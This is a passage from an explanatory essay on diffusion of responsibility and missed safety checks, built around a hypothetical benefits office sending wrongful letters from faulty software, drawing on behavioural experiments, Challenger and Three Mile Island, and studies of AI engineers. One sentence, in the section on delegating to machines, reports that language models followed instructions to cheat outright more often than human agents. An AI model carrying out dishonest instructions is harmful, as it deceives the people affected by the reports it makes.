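Falk and colleagues explain this rise without assuming that anyone feels less responsible. Suppose that a player values the lives of the eight mice at *c* times the value of €10, and believes there is a probability *p* that the other seven will all refuse. Refusing saves the mice only if the others refuse too, so it is worth *p* × *c* to her, while taking the money is worth 1. She takes the money if

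*c* ≤ 1/*p*

Someone who values the mice at €30 would refuse the money if she were deciding alone. In a group, she would take it if she thought there was at most a one-in-three chance that everyone else would refuse. She cares about the mice just as much, but thinks refusing is unlikely to achieve anything.

Players' stated beliefs fit this account. Players who thought it less likely that all the others would refuse took the money more often. Players could have adjusted their stated beliefs to justify their choices, so in a second experiment Falk and colleagues also asked 87 uninvolved observers to estimate the same probability. The observers gave similar answers, and both groups greatly overestimated the chance that everyone else would refuse.

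The second experiment replaced the mice with donations of €15 per person to a charity for children with cancer. The share of people who kept €10 for themselves was 39.7% among those deciding alone and 58.3% in groups of eight. When the groups played again after learning that their donation was lost, their share rose by 12.5 percentage points, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed.

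In another version, the eight players decided in turn and knew what the earlier players had done. Once somebody had taken the money and destroyed the group's €120 donation, about 95% of later players took the money too. While the donation was still intact, about 32% did, slightly less than the share among people deciding alone. If merely belonging to a group made people feel less responsible, these players should have taken the money more often than people deciding alone. However, they were protecting a larger donation, and many had just seen others behave generously.

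### When everyone has to agree

In the benefits office, one report of the fault would have stopped the letters. That makes the office more like a game in which the harmful option goes ahead only if everyone consents. In Falk and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, no player could save the mice alone when all eight decided at once.

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang ran such a game in 2007. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reports that 26% of people in that game chose a selfish split of money when they decided alone. When two people decided at the same time, and the selfish split took effect only if both chose it, 65% chose it. If their choices were independent, the selfish split would take effect in 0.65^2, or about 42%, of pairs. Adding a second person with a veto therefore made the harm more likely, as the third premise of the argument about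 missed checks requires.

This result is harder to explain by saying that players calculate that refusing is futile. When both players have to agree to the selfish split, a player's choice matters only if her partner has chosen it, and then her choice decides the outcome. She can get the extra money only by causing the harm, as if she were alone, and she can never truthfully say that the harm would have happened anyway.

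Behnk, Hao and Reuben (2017), in *Partners in Crime*, used the same rule and also asked people how they felt. A receiver had to choose one of ten options without knowing what they paid, and relied on a message from a sender who did know. A fair option paid everyone €10. An unfair one paid the receiver €3 and a lone sender up to €17. Senders chose which of these two options the message would point to at each of 14 levels of pay. Their choices showed the smallest gain for which they would harm the receiver. In some sessions the harmful message truthfully said that the receiver would get €3, and in others it falsely promised €10. When there were two senders, they could not communicate, and the harmful message went out only if both chose it.

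On average, senders with a partner demanded €1.40 less to choose the harmful message than senders acting alone. They also rated it more acceptable (3.0 versus 2.3 on a five-point scale), and those who sent it reported less guilt (2.7 versus 4.2 on a seven-point scale). Receivers, who had no reason to make excuses for the senders, also tended to find the message more acceptable when it came from two people. The guilt ratings are the weakest of these results because only 28 harmful messages were sent, and the people who sent them had chosen to do so.

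Another game added a second sender who received the money and delivered the message but had no say in it. The sender who decided demanded €3.95, compared with €3.43 from lone senders and €2.10 from senders with an active partner in the same deceptive version. So having a partner lowered the sender's demand only when the partner took part in the decision, not when the partner just shared the profit and faced the receiver.

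These results are some of the best support for the first premise, that sharing a task lowers felt responsibility, although guilt and acceptability are not quite the same as responsibility. *Shifting normative beliefs* (Behnk, Hao and Reuben, 2022), the version of the paper published five years later, concludes that people behave worse in groups because harmful acts come to seem more acceptable. Someone might feel fully responsible for an act and still think it less bad when two people do it.

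The experiment gives less support to the third premise. The harmful message went to 17 of 39 receivers who had one sender and 11 of 38 who had two. Each sender was easier to tempt when there was a partner, but the requirement that both agree more than offset this. The lower rate was partly due to the payoffs, because the terms that gave one sender the largest gain gave the other the smallest, which made agreement harder. Even so, the result shows that a second decision-maker can reduce harm while making each individual less scrupulous.

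Groups sometimes behave worse than individuals for reasons that have little to do with responsibility. Naked Capitalism (2019) reports research in which groups were more likely than individuals to pay to destroy an opponent's money, and diffusion of responsibility could not explain the difference. Group members who talk to each other may also find better arguments for selfishness, or learn that others are willing to ignore a norm. Behnk and colleagues ruled out both possibilities by not letting the senders communicate.

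### Handing the decision to someone else

A manager can avoid making an unpleasant decision by giving it to a subordinate or a consultant. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether this also avoids the blame. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 points to divide, each worth three Swiss francs. The first player could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair split that gave nine each to the first and second players and one each to the two receivers. The first player could also leave the choice to the second, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one receiver could give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

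In another version, the first player could delegate the choice to a computerized die, which produced the unfair split 40% of the time. The table shows the average number of points receivers took away when the outcome was unfair.

| Who chose the unfair split | Taken from the first player | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
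| The die, after the first player delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person reduced the first player's punishment by more than two-thirds. Delegating to the die reduced it less, although the die was about as likely as a human second player to choose the unfair split. Blame seems to shift more easily when another person can take it.

The experiment also indicates why people delegated. When receivers could punish, 56% of first players delegated the decision, but only 17% did when nobody could punish. If people had delegated mainly to ease their consciences, delegation should have been common in both cases. In a version with ten rounds, delegation became more common over time, apparently because players learned that it was profitable. Players seem more likely to have been using delegation as an excuse than to have felt less responsible.

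When punishment was possible, being able to shift the blame did not make unfair outcomes more common. They occurred in 39% of groups that allowed delegation and 38% of groups that did not. Without punishment, the figures were 80% and 65%, but there were only about 35 groups of each kind. John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber had found a clearer effect in 2010. Bartling and Fischbacher write that delegation in that earlier experiment led to more unfair outcomes because the person delegating felt less responsible and the agent felt he was only carrying out orders. That explanation combines diffusion and displacement of responsibility, and neither person has to see himself as the one who treated the recipient badly.

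An intermediary can also attract blame without having real power. Oexl and Grossman (2013) let an intermediary choose only between two unfair outcomes. The intermediary still received more punishment than when the other player chose an unfair outcome directly. The effect disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw between the two outcomes. A caseworker who can choose which flagged claimant gets a letter first, but feels unable to question the flags, might be in a similar position.

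### Acting when somebody else could act

In the economic games, researchers mostly ask people about responsibility after they have chosen. In *Beyond self-serving bias* (2017), Frederike Beyer and colleagues studied the moment when a person sees the result of their action. Participants watched a marble roll down a slope and could press a key to stop it before it crashed. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it crashed. In some rounds they played alone, and in others a second player could also stop the marble.

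Participants felt less control over the outcome when the other player could have acted, even when they had stopped the marble themselves. Their electrical brain response to the number of points they lost was also smaller, which suggests that they paid less attention to the result. Beyer and colleagues argue that considering what someone else might do makes it harder to choose an action, and that this difficulty weakens the sense of agency. Their explanation would apply even to someone who makes no excuses and fully intends to do her share.

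For the benefits office, the brain response may matter more than the ratings. A procurement officer who shares a decision with a vendor might pay less attention to the first complaints after the launch, and so be slower to learn that the software is faulty. But nobody has shown that the effect lasts the weeks it takes for complaints to arrive, since in the game the lost points appear immediately after a key press.

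Sharing responsibility has benefits too. Marwa El Zein, Bahador Bahrami and Ralph Hertwig argue in *Shared responsibility in collective decisions* (2019) that people often join groups because deciding with others protects them from regret, punishment and stress if things go badly. Groups can also make better decisions by pooling what their members know. In the office, shared responsibility could make it easier to stop the launch. An officer who suspects a fault but fears her director's anger might not delay the letters on her own authority, but might vote to delay them as one of three people on a panel.

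The experiments suggest that people sometimes feel less responsible and sometimes use others as an excuse, depending on the situation. The second explanation fits a missed check less well, because players in these games knew whom they were harming and by how much. The officer would need an excuse only if she suspected that the software was poor and preferred not to find out. The vendor's assurance would then protect her if anyone asked.

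### A computer as the other decision-maker

Kirchkamp and Strobel adapted the game in which both players have to agree, replacing one of the two decision-makers with a computer. A person still received the money for the computer's seat, so the only change was who made the second choice. The selfish option paid €12 for each of the two seats and €2 to the recipient, and the fair option paid everyone €10. The computer chose the selfish option as often as people had in earlier sessions, and participants knew this.

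Whether the partner was a person or a computer had no detectable effect on how responsible or guilty people felt, and only a small, insignificant effect on what they chose. According to the highlights of the version published in 2019, people made selfish choices more often when they shared the decision with a computer than when they decided alone. These results suggest that a machine can take the place of a human partner in a shared decision, but the evidence is not firm, because an earlier conference abstract with the same title (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017) reported that the type of partner strongly affected perceived responsibility.

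People may be less willing to hand a moral decision over to a machine entirely. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl in which people could delegate a decision affecting someone else to a person or to an algorithm. The algorithm reproduced choices people had made in an earlier game, but 73% of participants still preferred the person. Observers also rewarded delegation to a person more generously than delegation to a computer, whatever the outcome. Delegating to a machine, like delegating to Bartling and Fischbacher's die, may do little to shift blame.

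People's honesty can depend more on how they instruct a machine than on whether they use one. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues asked people to report die rolls, with higher numbers earning more money. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report them. When they only had to set the machine's goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, fewer than one in six chose full honesty.

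Setting a goal lets people benefit from a lie without spelling it out. Someone who turns a dial towards profit presumably has a fair idea of what will happen, so the finding is better evidence that people use an excuse than that they fail to notice their own role. The study also found that language models followed instructions to cheat outright more often than human agents did. An agency could create similar conditions by telling a vendor to maximize the money recovered from fraud, without asking for false accusations.

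Supervising a machine is different because the person has to notice a problem before there is a decision to make. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports two studies of what influences drivers' decisions to take back control from a self-driving car. In the first, people generally accepted that they were responsible when operating such a car. But those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough of the situation to take over, and their sense of agency did not significantly influence whether they intended to do so. This counts against the second premise, that lower felt responsibility reduces checking, because trust affected vigilance among people who accepted responsibility. However, stated intentions are only a rough guide to what drivers would do.

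### Why blame can fall on someone who felt little responsibility

People hold a human more responsible for a team's failure when the human's partner is an AI than when the partner is another human, whether they are judging themselves or someone else. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* found this in all four of its studies, with 1,801 people recruited online. Participants read about a two-member team that assessed loan applications at a bank. An audit had found the team at fault, for example because it discriminated against applicants, but participants did not know which member had made the mistake. They divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

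The human's extra share ranged from 7 to 14 points and was similar for a serious offence and a filing error. In the fourth study, people who imagined themselves on the team gave themselves 55.6 points when paired with an AI and 45.3 when paired with a colleague. For a stranger called Jo, the figures were 64.1 and 55.1. People judged Jo more harshly than themselves, but an AI partner raised the human's share in both cases.

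This seems to happen because people see a machine as less free to choose. In the second study, participants' ratings of each partner's autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect. The researchers did not vary autonomy, so this is only a correlation. How much of a mind participants saw in the partner did not explain the effect, and neither did a feeling that AI threatened their own worth.

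The AI received between about a third and a half of the total responsibility. This is consistent with Longin, Bahrami and Deroy's finding in *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023) that people see even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, although they also see the assistants as tools.

Participants in the 2026 study judged who was to blame for a known failure in work they had not done themselves. Someone doing routine loan approvals has no failure to explain and may not be thinking about responsibility at all.

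In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how blame for real accidents can fall on a person who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then jammed open, and water drained out of the reactor. Other valves, left closed after a routine test two days earlier, blocked the backup supply, and nothing in the control room showed this. With no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator tank, the operators concluded that there was too much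 water and turned off the remaining emergency pumps.

Turning off the pumps made the accident far worse. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but points out that other people had designed the control room that misled them. The plant's managers had also known about the clogging for weeks without shutting down the reactor, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. These decisions were less visible than the operators' final action.

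Bartling and Fischbacher developed a measure of responsibility that helps explain why the last person in a chain attracts so much blame. Each person's share of responsibility equals their share of the total rise in the probability of the bad outcome. In their experiments, this measure predicted punishment better than measures based on how unequal the outcome was or how unkind someone's intentions were.

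Suppose an observer puts the initial chance of wrongful letters at 20%. She thinks the procurement officer's approval raised it to 50%, and the caseworker raised it to 100% by posting them. The officer then added 30 of the 80 percentage points and the caseworker added 50, so the caseworker gets about 63% of the responsibility. But if the observer knew that the caseworker posted a letter for every flag, she would conclude that the officer's approval had already raised the chance to 100%, and the caseworker's share would be zero. The caseworker's share therefore depends on how free the observer thinks the caseworker was to act differently, and the 2026 study suggests that people assume a person has more freedom when their teammate is a machine.

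During the trial month, the caseworker has not heard of any mistakes, and following the flags gives her little sense of deciding anything. Once the letters turn out to be wrong, everybody can see that opening a few payslips would have revealed the fault. She may agree and sincerely tell an inquiry that she was responsible, although she did not feel responsible at the time.

Expecting blame could have made her check the payslips, just as people in the control-room experiments loafed less when they expected individual feedback. But she would have had to expect it while there was still time to check, and someone who believes the software works has little reason to expect blame.

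## Other explanations that predict the same missed check

People may feel less responsible for a shared task but skip a check for some other reason. At least five other explanations also predict that the agency would post thousands of wrongful letters, and most of them would apply even if everyone involved felt fully responsible. To tell the explanations apart, it helps to change one fact about the benefits case at a time and ask whether anyone would then have checked.

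### Reasonable reliance on a specialist

A person relies reasonably on others when she skips a check because she has good grounds to believe that someone competent has done it. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that this is often rational. If B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a claim, then B has good reasons to believe it too. B's reasons are evidence that A has made the necessary inquiry, not evidence for the claim itself. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Anyone who insisted on verifying everything personally would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

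Hardwig grants that someone who relies on another person can hold a justified belief that is false, even when that other person never had good reasons for it. The procurement officer could therefore have reasoned correctly even if she was mistaken in assuming that the vendor had tested the software properly.

But her position is weaker than that of Hardwig's physicists. Hardwig accepts that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the answer, as a vendor does. A chain of reliance must also end with somebody who has the evidence, and in the benefits case the chain is circular. The engineer relies on the agency to test the software on local claims, the agency relies on the vendor, and each sees only one link, which looks reasonable.

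How much she may take on trust also depends on how long checking would take. Suppose that undoing a bad launch would take 5,000 hours of staff time. A three-week test takes an analyst 120 hours, so on staff time alone it is worthwhile only if it has more than a 2.4% chance of averting a bad launch. An email asking which data the accuracy figure came from takes ten minutes, and is worthwhile if that chance is above one in 30,000. Trust in the vendor could justify skipping the test without justifying her failure to send the email. Counting the harm to claimants would lower both thresholds.

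She could ask a second expert about the vendor, but Hardwig points out that this only means relying on another person too. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that criteria for choosing between experts almost always fail people who are genuinely at a loss about whom to trust. An officer who can't test software may be equally unable to tell a good assurance from a poor one.

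Reliance depends on what an officer thinks a particular person has done, whereas diffusion requires only that others share the task. If an officer is relying on the vendor, adding ten colleagues who know nothing about testing should not affect her decision, but a report from a respected laboratory should. She would arrange a test if she learned that nobody had tested the system on local claims, while an officer affected by diffusion might still not arrange one.

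### A duty that nobody received

The problem of many hands is strictly the difficulty of deciding whom to blame when work is divided among many people. It helps explain a missed check if that division also assigned the check to no one.

One reason such gaps survive, according to the political theorist Dennis Thompson in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), is that people who knew about a defect in the organization may have lacked the power to fix it, while people with the power may not have known about it.

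Software makes the gaps more likely. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) update a 1996 analysis by their co-author, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Nissenbaum found the problem of many hands at four levels. No single person in a software company makes all the development decisions, separate groups write separate modules, finished systems depend on other systems, and a fault may lie in the hardware or in its connection with the code. Machine learning adds general-purpose models that one company trains and another adapts to a narrow use. Cooper and colleagues say it is hard to separate the maker's duty to state a component's limits from the user's duty to check that it suits the purpose.

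The division by 13 falls into this gap. If the contract does not mention local testing, the vendor can think it has done its part by reporting accuracy on its own data, and the agency by obtaining the report.

On this explanation, the officer would probably not have tested the software even if she had known that nobody else would, because the test was not on her list and she had no budget for it. The explanation does not depend on what she believed the vendor had done. Thompson's remedy is to add people with more precisely defined responsibilities, so extra people help as long as one of them is assigned the task. This explanation is also the easiest to test, because contracts and job descriptions exist before the failure. If the test was assigned to the officer in those documents and she had read them, the explanation is wrong in her case.

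An inquiry has to look at individuals to find out which explanation applies. Thompson criticizes the commission on the attacks of September 2001 for listing failures, such as "information was not shared", without naming who had failed to share it. A report that the agency "did not validate the software" would be just as unhelpful, because it fits every explanation in this section.

### Warnings that come to look normal

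On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, the rubber-like seals in the joints of a booster rocket. The night before, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer had advised against launching below 53°F. It was 36°F at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. A presidential commission portrayed NASA's managers as knowingly taking a chance to keep to the schedule.

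The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with the same view and abandoned it after spending more than a year in the records. In *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), she recounts that the supposed rule violations had followed NASA's rules. For example, a manager's waiver of a launch constraint was a signed document showing that the problem had gone through an extra review, not a sign that the manager had ignored the constraint.

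Engineers had found O-ring damage after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed it and classed it as an acceptable risk, and flights continued. Every safe return supported the next decision to accept the risk. The warnings were mixed, since flights without damage followed flights with it. Some were weak, because the damage seemed to have a cause that was unlikely to recur. Later, the warnings became so frequent that they seemed routine. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

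Vaughan's other main concept, structural secrecy, explains why nobody outside the project intervened. *System Effects* defines it as the way an organization's structure, and its overseers' dependence on others for information, hide how serious a problem is. Everyone at NASA knew about the damage itself. But the launch review had four tiers, and the thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the bottom had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the top. Senior reviewers had only the analysis that the project groups sent them.

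Engineers examined Challenger's seals repeatedly, so they had not all left the checking to someone else. The problems were what they concluded and how much of it reached their superiors. Extra reviewers reading the same two pages would probably have made the same decision, just as extra checkers cannot find a fault that is missing from the vendor's data.

This explanation would fit the benefits case only if the details were different. Suppose the caseworker reports several odd flags in the first week. The vendor adjusts a setting, and the next batch looks better. By the third week the office regards a few wrong flags as normal, and the director reads in a single line that errors are within tolerance. The letters still go out, even though people have checked the software several times.

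Vaughan's account draws on an unusually full record, including more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, but it is one researcher's reading of one case. It seemed to gain support in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia was lost after NASA had over the years come to accept damage from falling foam. Vaughan's 1996 book on Challenger had predicted another accident, and the Columbia investigators found the same organizational causes. However, Vaughan worked for that investigation and wrote chapter 8 of its report, which contains those findings, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

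### An error that one person would make alone

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the mistakes that automation bias causes into errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction. A caseworker who sends a letter because the system wrongly flagged a case commits an error of commission.

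Automation bias can lead people to miss a check even when they work alone. Jon McNeill, then the president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot in the weeks before its first fatal crash in the United States, in 2016. Kahn and colleagues recount that he admitted to missing exits while absorbed in emails and calls. The driver who died in the crash had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts.

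This could also be described as diffusion, with the machine as the other party. Kahn and colleagues write that users delegate more responsibility to a system than it can handle. To test whether other people matter, one would have to remove them and keep the software. If a caseworker is the only person involved and still opens no payslips, she cannot be leaving the job to colleagues. In Skitka's simulated flights, single students did no worse than pairs, which suggests that people miss checks even without colleagues to rely on.

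This rival explanation accounts for only part of the case. The caseworker acts on the software's flags, but the engineer and the officer do not. When the officer accepts the vendor's assurance, she is trusting the people who vouched for the software rather than the software's output.

### Somebody knew and kept quiet

Concealment means that a person knew of the fault, or had strong reason to suspect it, and gained by saying nothing. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan discusses a common version of this idea, in which the manager is an "amoral calculator" who breaks a rule whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Two well-known cases support it. Executives in the heavy electrical equipment industry admitted they knew their price-fixing was illegal, and Ford documents compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto with a monetary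 value for the lives that would otherwise be lost.

Such calculation may be unusual. Vaughan cites Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found evidence in only two that anyone had carefully weighed costs and benefits. Silence may be more common, because people can hide a fault out of fear without calculating anything. Employees can also break the law together without any of them knowing it, if each does one legitimate step in a chain.

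If the engineer had noticed that his program could not handle quarterly pay, and his bonus depended on the sale, he would keep quiet no matter how many people were involved. Adding another person helps only if that person can see the evidence and has nothing to gain from silence.

It is harder than it sounds to establish what a person knew. The commission on Challenger reported that a NASA technician, Leon Ray, had called the booster design unacceptable in 1977. Vaughan found that Ray had written that making no change was unacceptable, and had listed changes that would solve the problem. The engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" in 1985, but the word was also an official category that NASA applied to more than 700 shuttle parts, and colleagues did not read it as an alarm. Investigators who search the vendor's emails for the word "error" could misread them in the same way.

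### What each explanation predicts

In the table, being alone means having the same job and workload, but knowing that nobody else will test the software.

| Explanation | Would the person have checked if alone? | Did the person know of the problem? | Did the person believe a particular other had checked? | Does adding people change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Yes | No | Not necessarily | Each person checks less |
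| Reasonable reliance | Yes | No | Yes, on good grounds | Only if the newcomer seems to have tested the software |
| Unassigned duty | Probably not | Perhaps, but without the power to act | Not necessarily | Only if somebody gets the duty |
| Structural secrecy or a normalized warning | No | Knew of the fault but not how serious it was | Often | Little, if all read the same summary |
| Automation bias | No | No | No, trusted the software | Little, if newcomers trust it too |
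| Concealment | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the newcomer sees the evidence and has no stake |

Diffusion and reasonable reliance are the hardest to separate, because under both the officer would have checked if she had been alone. Experimenters could truthfully tell officers that nobody had tested a program yet, and vary only how many people could test it. Reliance predicts no difference, since there is no earlier check to rely on, while diffusion predicts less testing when more people could do it. The volunteer's dilemma, in which each person merely hopes to avoid the effort, also predicts less testing, so the experimenters would have to ask the officers how responsible they felt as well.

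After a real failure, the officer's other contracts may provide a rough substitute. They will probably differ in whether the vendor gave an assurance and whether she was the only reviewer. If she tested less whenever she had an assurance, however many reviewers there were, reliance is the better explanation. If she tested less whenever there were other reviewers, with or without an assurance, diffusion is the better explanation. If she never tested anything, the cause is probably her job description or her workload. The comparison would be imperfect, since agencies presumably assign more reviewers to large and complicated purchases.

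Different explanations can also apply to different people in the same failure. The engineer may never have been assigned the check, the officer may have trusted the vendor, and the caseworker may have trusted the screen. All three could then tell an inquiry that they thought somebody else had checked, even though diffusion of responsibility had affected none of them.

### Whether "diffusion" only renames the outcome

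A sceptic could object that diffusion of responsibility only names the fact that several people could have run a test and none did, without explaining it. If the only evidence that responsibility diffused is that nobody checked, the explanation is circular, and no failure could count against it.

The objection is fair when people use "diffusion of responsibility" to explain a failure after it has happened. It does not apply to the experiments, because the researchers controlled the supposed cause. Before the seizure began, Darley and Latané decided how many other people each student would believe were listening, and the students could have responded equally often in every condition. Some later experiments did find no effect. For example, people who checked one after the other, without seeing each other's findings, showed no loafing.

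Varying the number of people shows that the presence of others matters, but not that it matters because people feel less responsible. To show that, researchers must measure the feeling separately from whether the person acted. This evidence is thinner and mixed. People who shared a decision to deceive reported less guilt than those who decided alone, but people who shared the job of monitoring a chemical plant checked less without feeling significantly less liable.

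An inquiry into a real failure can use records from before anyone knew the outcome. An email in which the officer wrote that testing was no longer really her concern, now that two other departments were involved, would be good evidence of diffusion. So would a rise in checking after a manager told one person that she alone would do it, if the job had officially been hers all along. Later accounts are weaker evidence. Hindsight can also influence whom investigators ask. Of the 15 working engineers in the teleconference before the Challenger launch, the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching.

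The rival explanations can be circular in the same way. After any disaster, an investigator could easily find normalized deviance by treating every earlier compromise as a step towards it. Vaughan partly avoided this by looking beyond the part that failed. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other shuttle components. She also found a document, written before the first flight, that set out the procedure behind them. Missed errors alone don't establish automation bias either, because someone who sensibly trusts a very accurate system will still let a few through.

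### Why capable people did not ask

Supporters of the diffusion explanation object in turn that a gap in the contract does not stop an intelligent officer from asking who will test the software. The agency's structure may explain why nobody told her to ask, but not why she didn't think of it or didn't bother.

Boisjoly, who had argued hardest against the Challenger launch, made a similar complaint after reading a draft of Vaughan's book: "You make us sound like puppets." Thompson also makes a psychological claim, that when many people contribute to a harm, those who bear some responsibility are less likely to see that they do. This is close to the first premise of the diffusion argument, though Thompson offers no experiment to support it.

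Vaughan accepts that a full explanation must combine structure, culture and individual choice. Vaughan writes that NASA's engineers had learned, in training and at work, to accept tight budgets, rules and hierarchy. One told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but that he was "not of that grade structure". This sounds like deference to rank, and he did not say he had expected a colleague to object for him. But he said this about six weeks after the accident and may have felt differently on the night.

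Vaughan also writes that NASA's staff believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules. People who believe this can feel entirely responsible for safety and think they have met that responsibility.

The structural explanations therefore need some psychology, but it need not be diffusion. Suppose a colleague asks the officer whether anyone has run the software on local claims. If the question had never occurred to her, she might arrange a test that afternoon. If she defers to rank, she would wait for her director's approval, and if she thinks the assurance settles the matter, she would point to the file. An officer affected by diffusion might agree that it was a good question and suggest that her colleague ask the vendor.

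## Evidence from engineers, buyers and frontline operators at work

Most participants in the bystander and loafing experiments were students who shared a brief task with strangers. The fourth premise of the diffusion argument is that engineers, buyers and operators are in much the same position, although they have job descriptions, training and colleagues they can ask. The workplace evidence is uneven. Engineers have taken part in a large randomized experiment and several interview studies, while the evidence on buyers comes mainly from interviews. Researchers have often studied shared checks in hospitals but have rarely measured whether the second check was independent.

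### A team or a named reviewer

At Meta, which owns Facebook, another engineer has to accept a software change before it goes into use. The engineer who wrote the change can ask a particular colleague to review it or send it to a whole team. Engineers often choose a team, sometimes because they don't know who the best reviewer would be. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that this slowed reviews because each team member left the job to the others.

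They tested the idea in spring 2023 by randomly dividing about 12,500 authors into two equal groups. In one group, changes sent only to a team were handled as usual. In the other, the software also assigned the review to one person, picked at random from the three reviewers Meta's recommendation program ranked highest for that change.

Adding a named reviewer cut the time in review by 11.6%. This measure includes the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer, but not the time its author spends reworking it. Reviewers spent about as long looking at each change as before, so they do not seem to have rushed. One engineer worried that the new reviews would take time away from other reviews, but changes that already had a named reviewer took no longer than before. Meta then adopted the system for all changes sent only to a team.

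This is the best evidence for the fourth premise. Reviews took longer when nobody in particular had to do them, even though the reviewers were trained, reviewing was part of their job, and they could message each other. Giving the duty to a named person reduced the effect.

The reduction at Meta was modest compared with the effect in the seizure experiment, where students who thought they were alone reported the emergency 44% faster than those who thought there was one other witness. But Meta's named reviewers still had a team behind them, so Meta's experiment may understate the effect of sole responsibility.

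It is less clear why naming someone helped. Rigby and colleagues hoped that reviewers would feel ownership, but did not measure whether reviewers felt it. A named reviewer might instead expect the author to blame her for a delay, or be more likely to notice the request. The volunteer's dilemma also predicts that naming someone would help.

Alternatively, the program may have sent changes to people who knew the code better. An earlier experiment at Meta makes this explanation less likely. When the company improved its reviewer recommendations, one of the top three suggested reviewers took part in the review 73% of the time, up from 59%, but reviews did not become detectably faster.

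The researchers also did not count the faults that reviewers found. Time spent on a page is a poor substitute, because students in the robot experiment searched for just as long but missed more defects. The Meta experiment therefore shows that shared reviews happen later, not that they are worse or that nobody does them.

The effect of delaying a check depends on what happens by default. At Meta, a change stays out of the product until somebody reviews it, so a late review delays the change and its author has a reason to chase the reviewers. In the benefits agency, the letters go out unless somebody objects, so if the agency puts off testing until after the trial month, it launches without a test.

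### Where developers think their job ends

Engineers can review a colleague's code without looking outside their company, but the engineer in the benefits case would have had to look at how the software behaved on a customer's data. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers about harms of this kind. The engineers readily acknowledged that their systems could do harm, but nearly always thought someone outside their own team should deal with it.

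Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, which means building software from self-contained parts so that people can work on one part without knowing the details of the others. One participant had used existing components to build a machine translation demo. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he had used, because it was open source, and he did not think it was his job to deal with biased translations. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the client who deployed the service had final responsibility.

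The benefits engineer believes almost exactly that. But the translation engineer was counting on a particular kind of specialist and had a reason to think that this person would know what to do, so his belief is closer to reliance than to diffusion of responsibility.

Other interviews in the same study fit other explanations. One engineer had no time for responsible AI, and nobody above him had told him to worry about it, so the duty was unassigned. A technical lead who built virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that program managers stood between him and the users, and he seems to have preferred not to know.

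Some participants acted on harm they could see. A client asked one engineer's team to track the movements of garment workers. The engineer watched the client's videos, which showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She may have been the only person on the team who watched them. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client withdrew.

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, found that 21 people who develop AI in Australia spread responsibility over lawmakers, employers, clients, users and the machines. One relied on a company motto but could not remember what its initials stood for. Several treated the client as the person in charge, which is closer to displacement of responsibility than to diffusion. But they also accepted some responsibility themselves, because their clients did not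 understand the technology well enough to make the technical decisions.

Interviews with managers suggest that responsibility can also shift between groups within a company. Engineers and ethics staff tend to see product managers, who set a software team's priorities, as the people who decide whether to act on an ethical concern. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in similar jobs. The managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that senior leaders had set. Uncertainty and a sense of diffused responsibility held them back, while leadership commitment and company principles were associated with some responsible practices being up to 14 times more likely. The survey cannot show that these factors caused the difference, since companies with committed leaders may also have more money and staff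 for such work.

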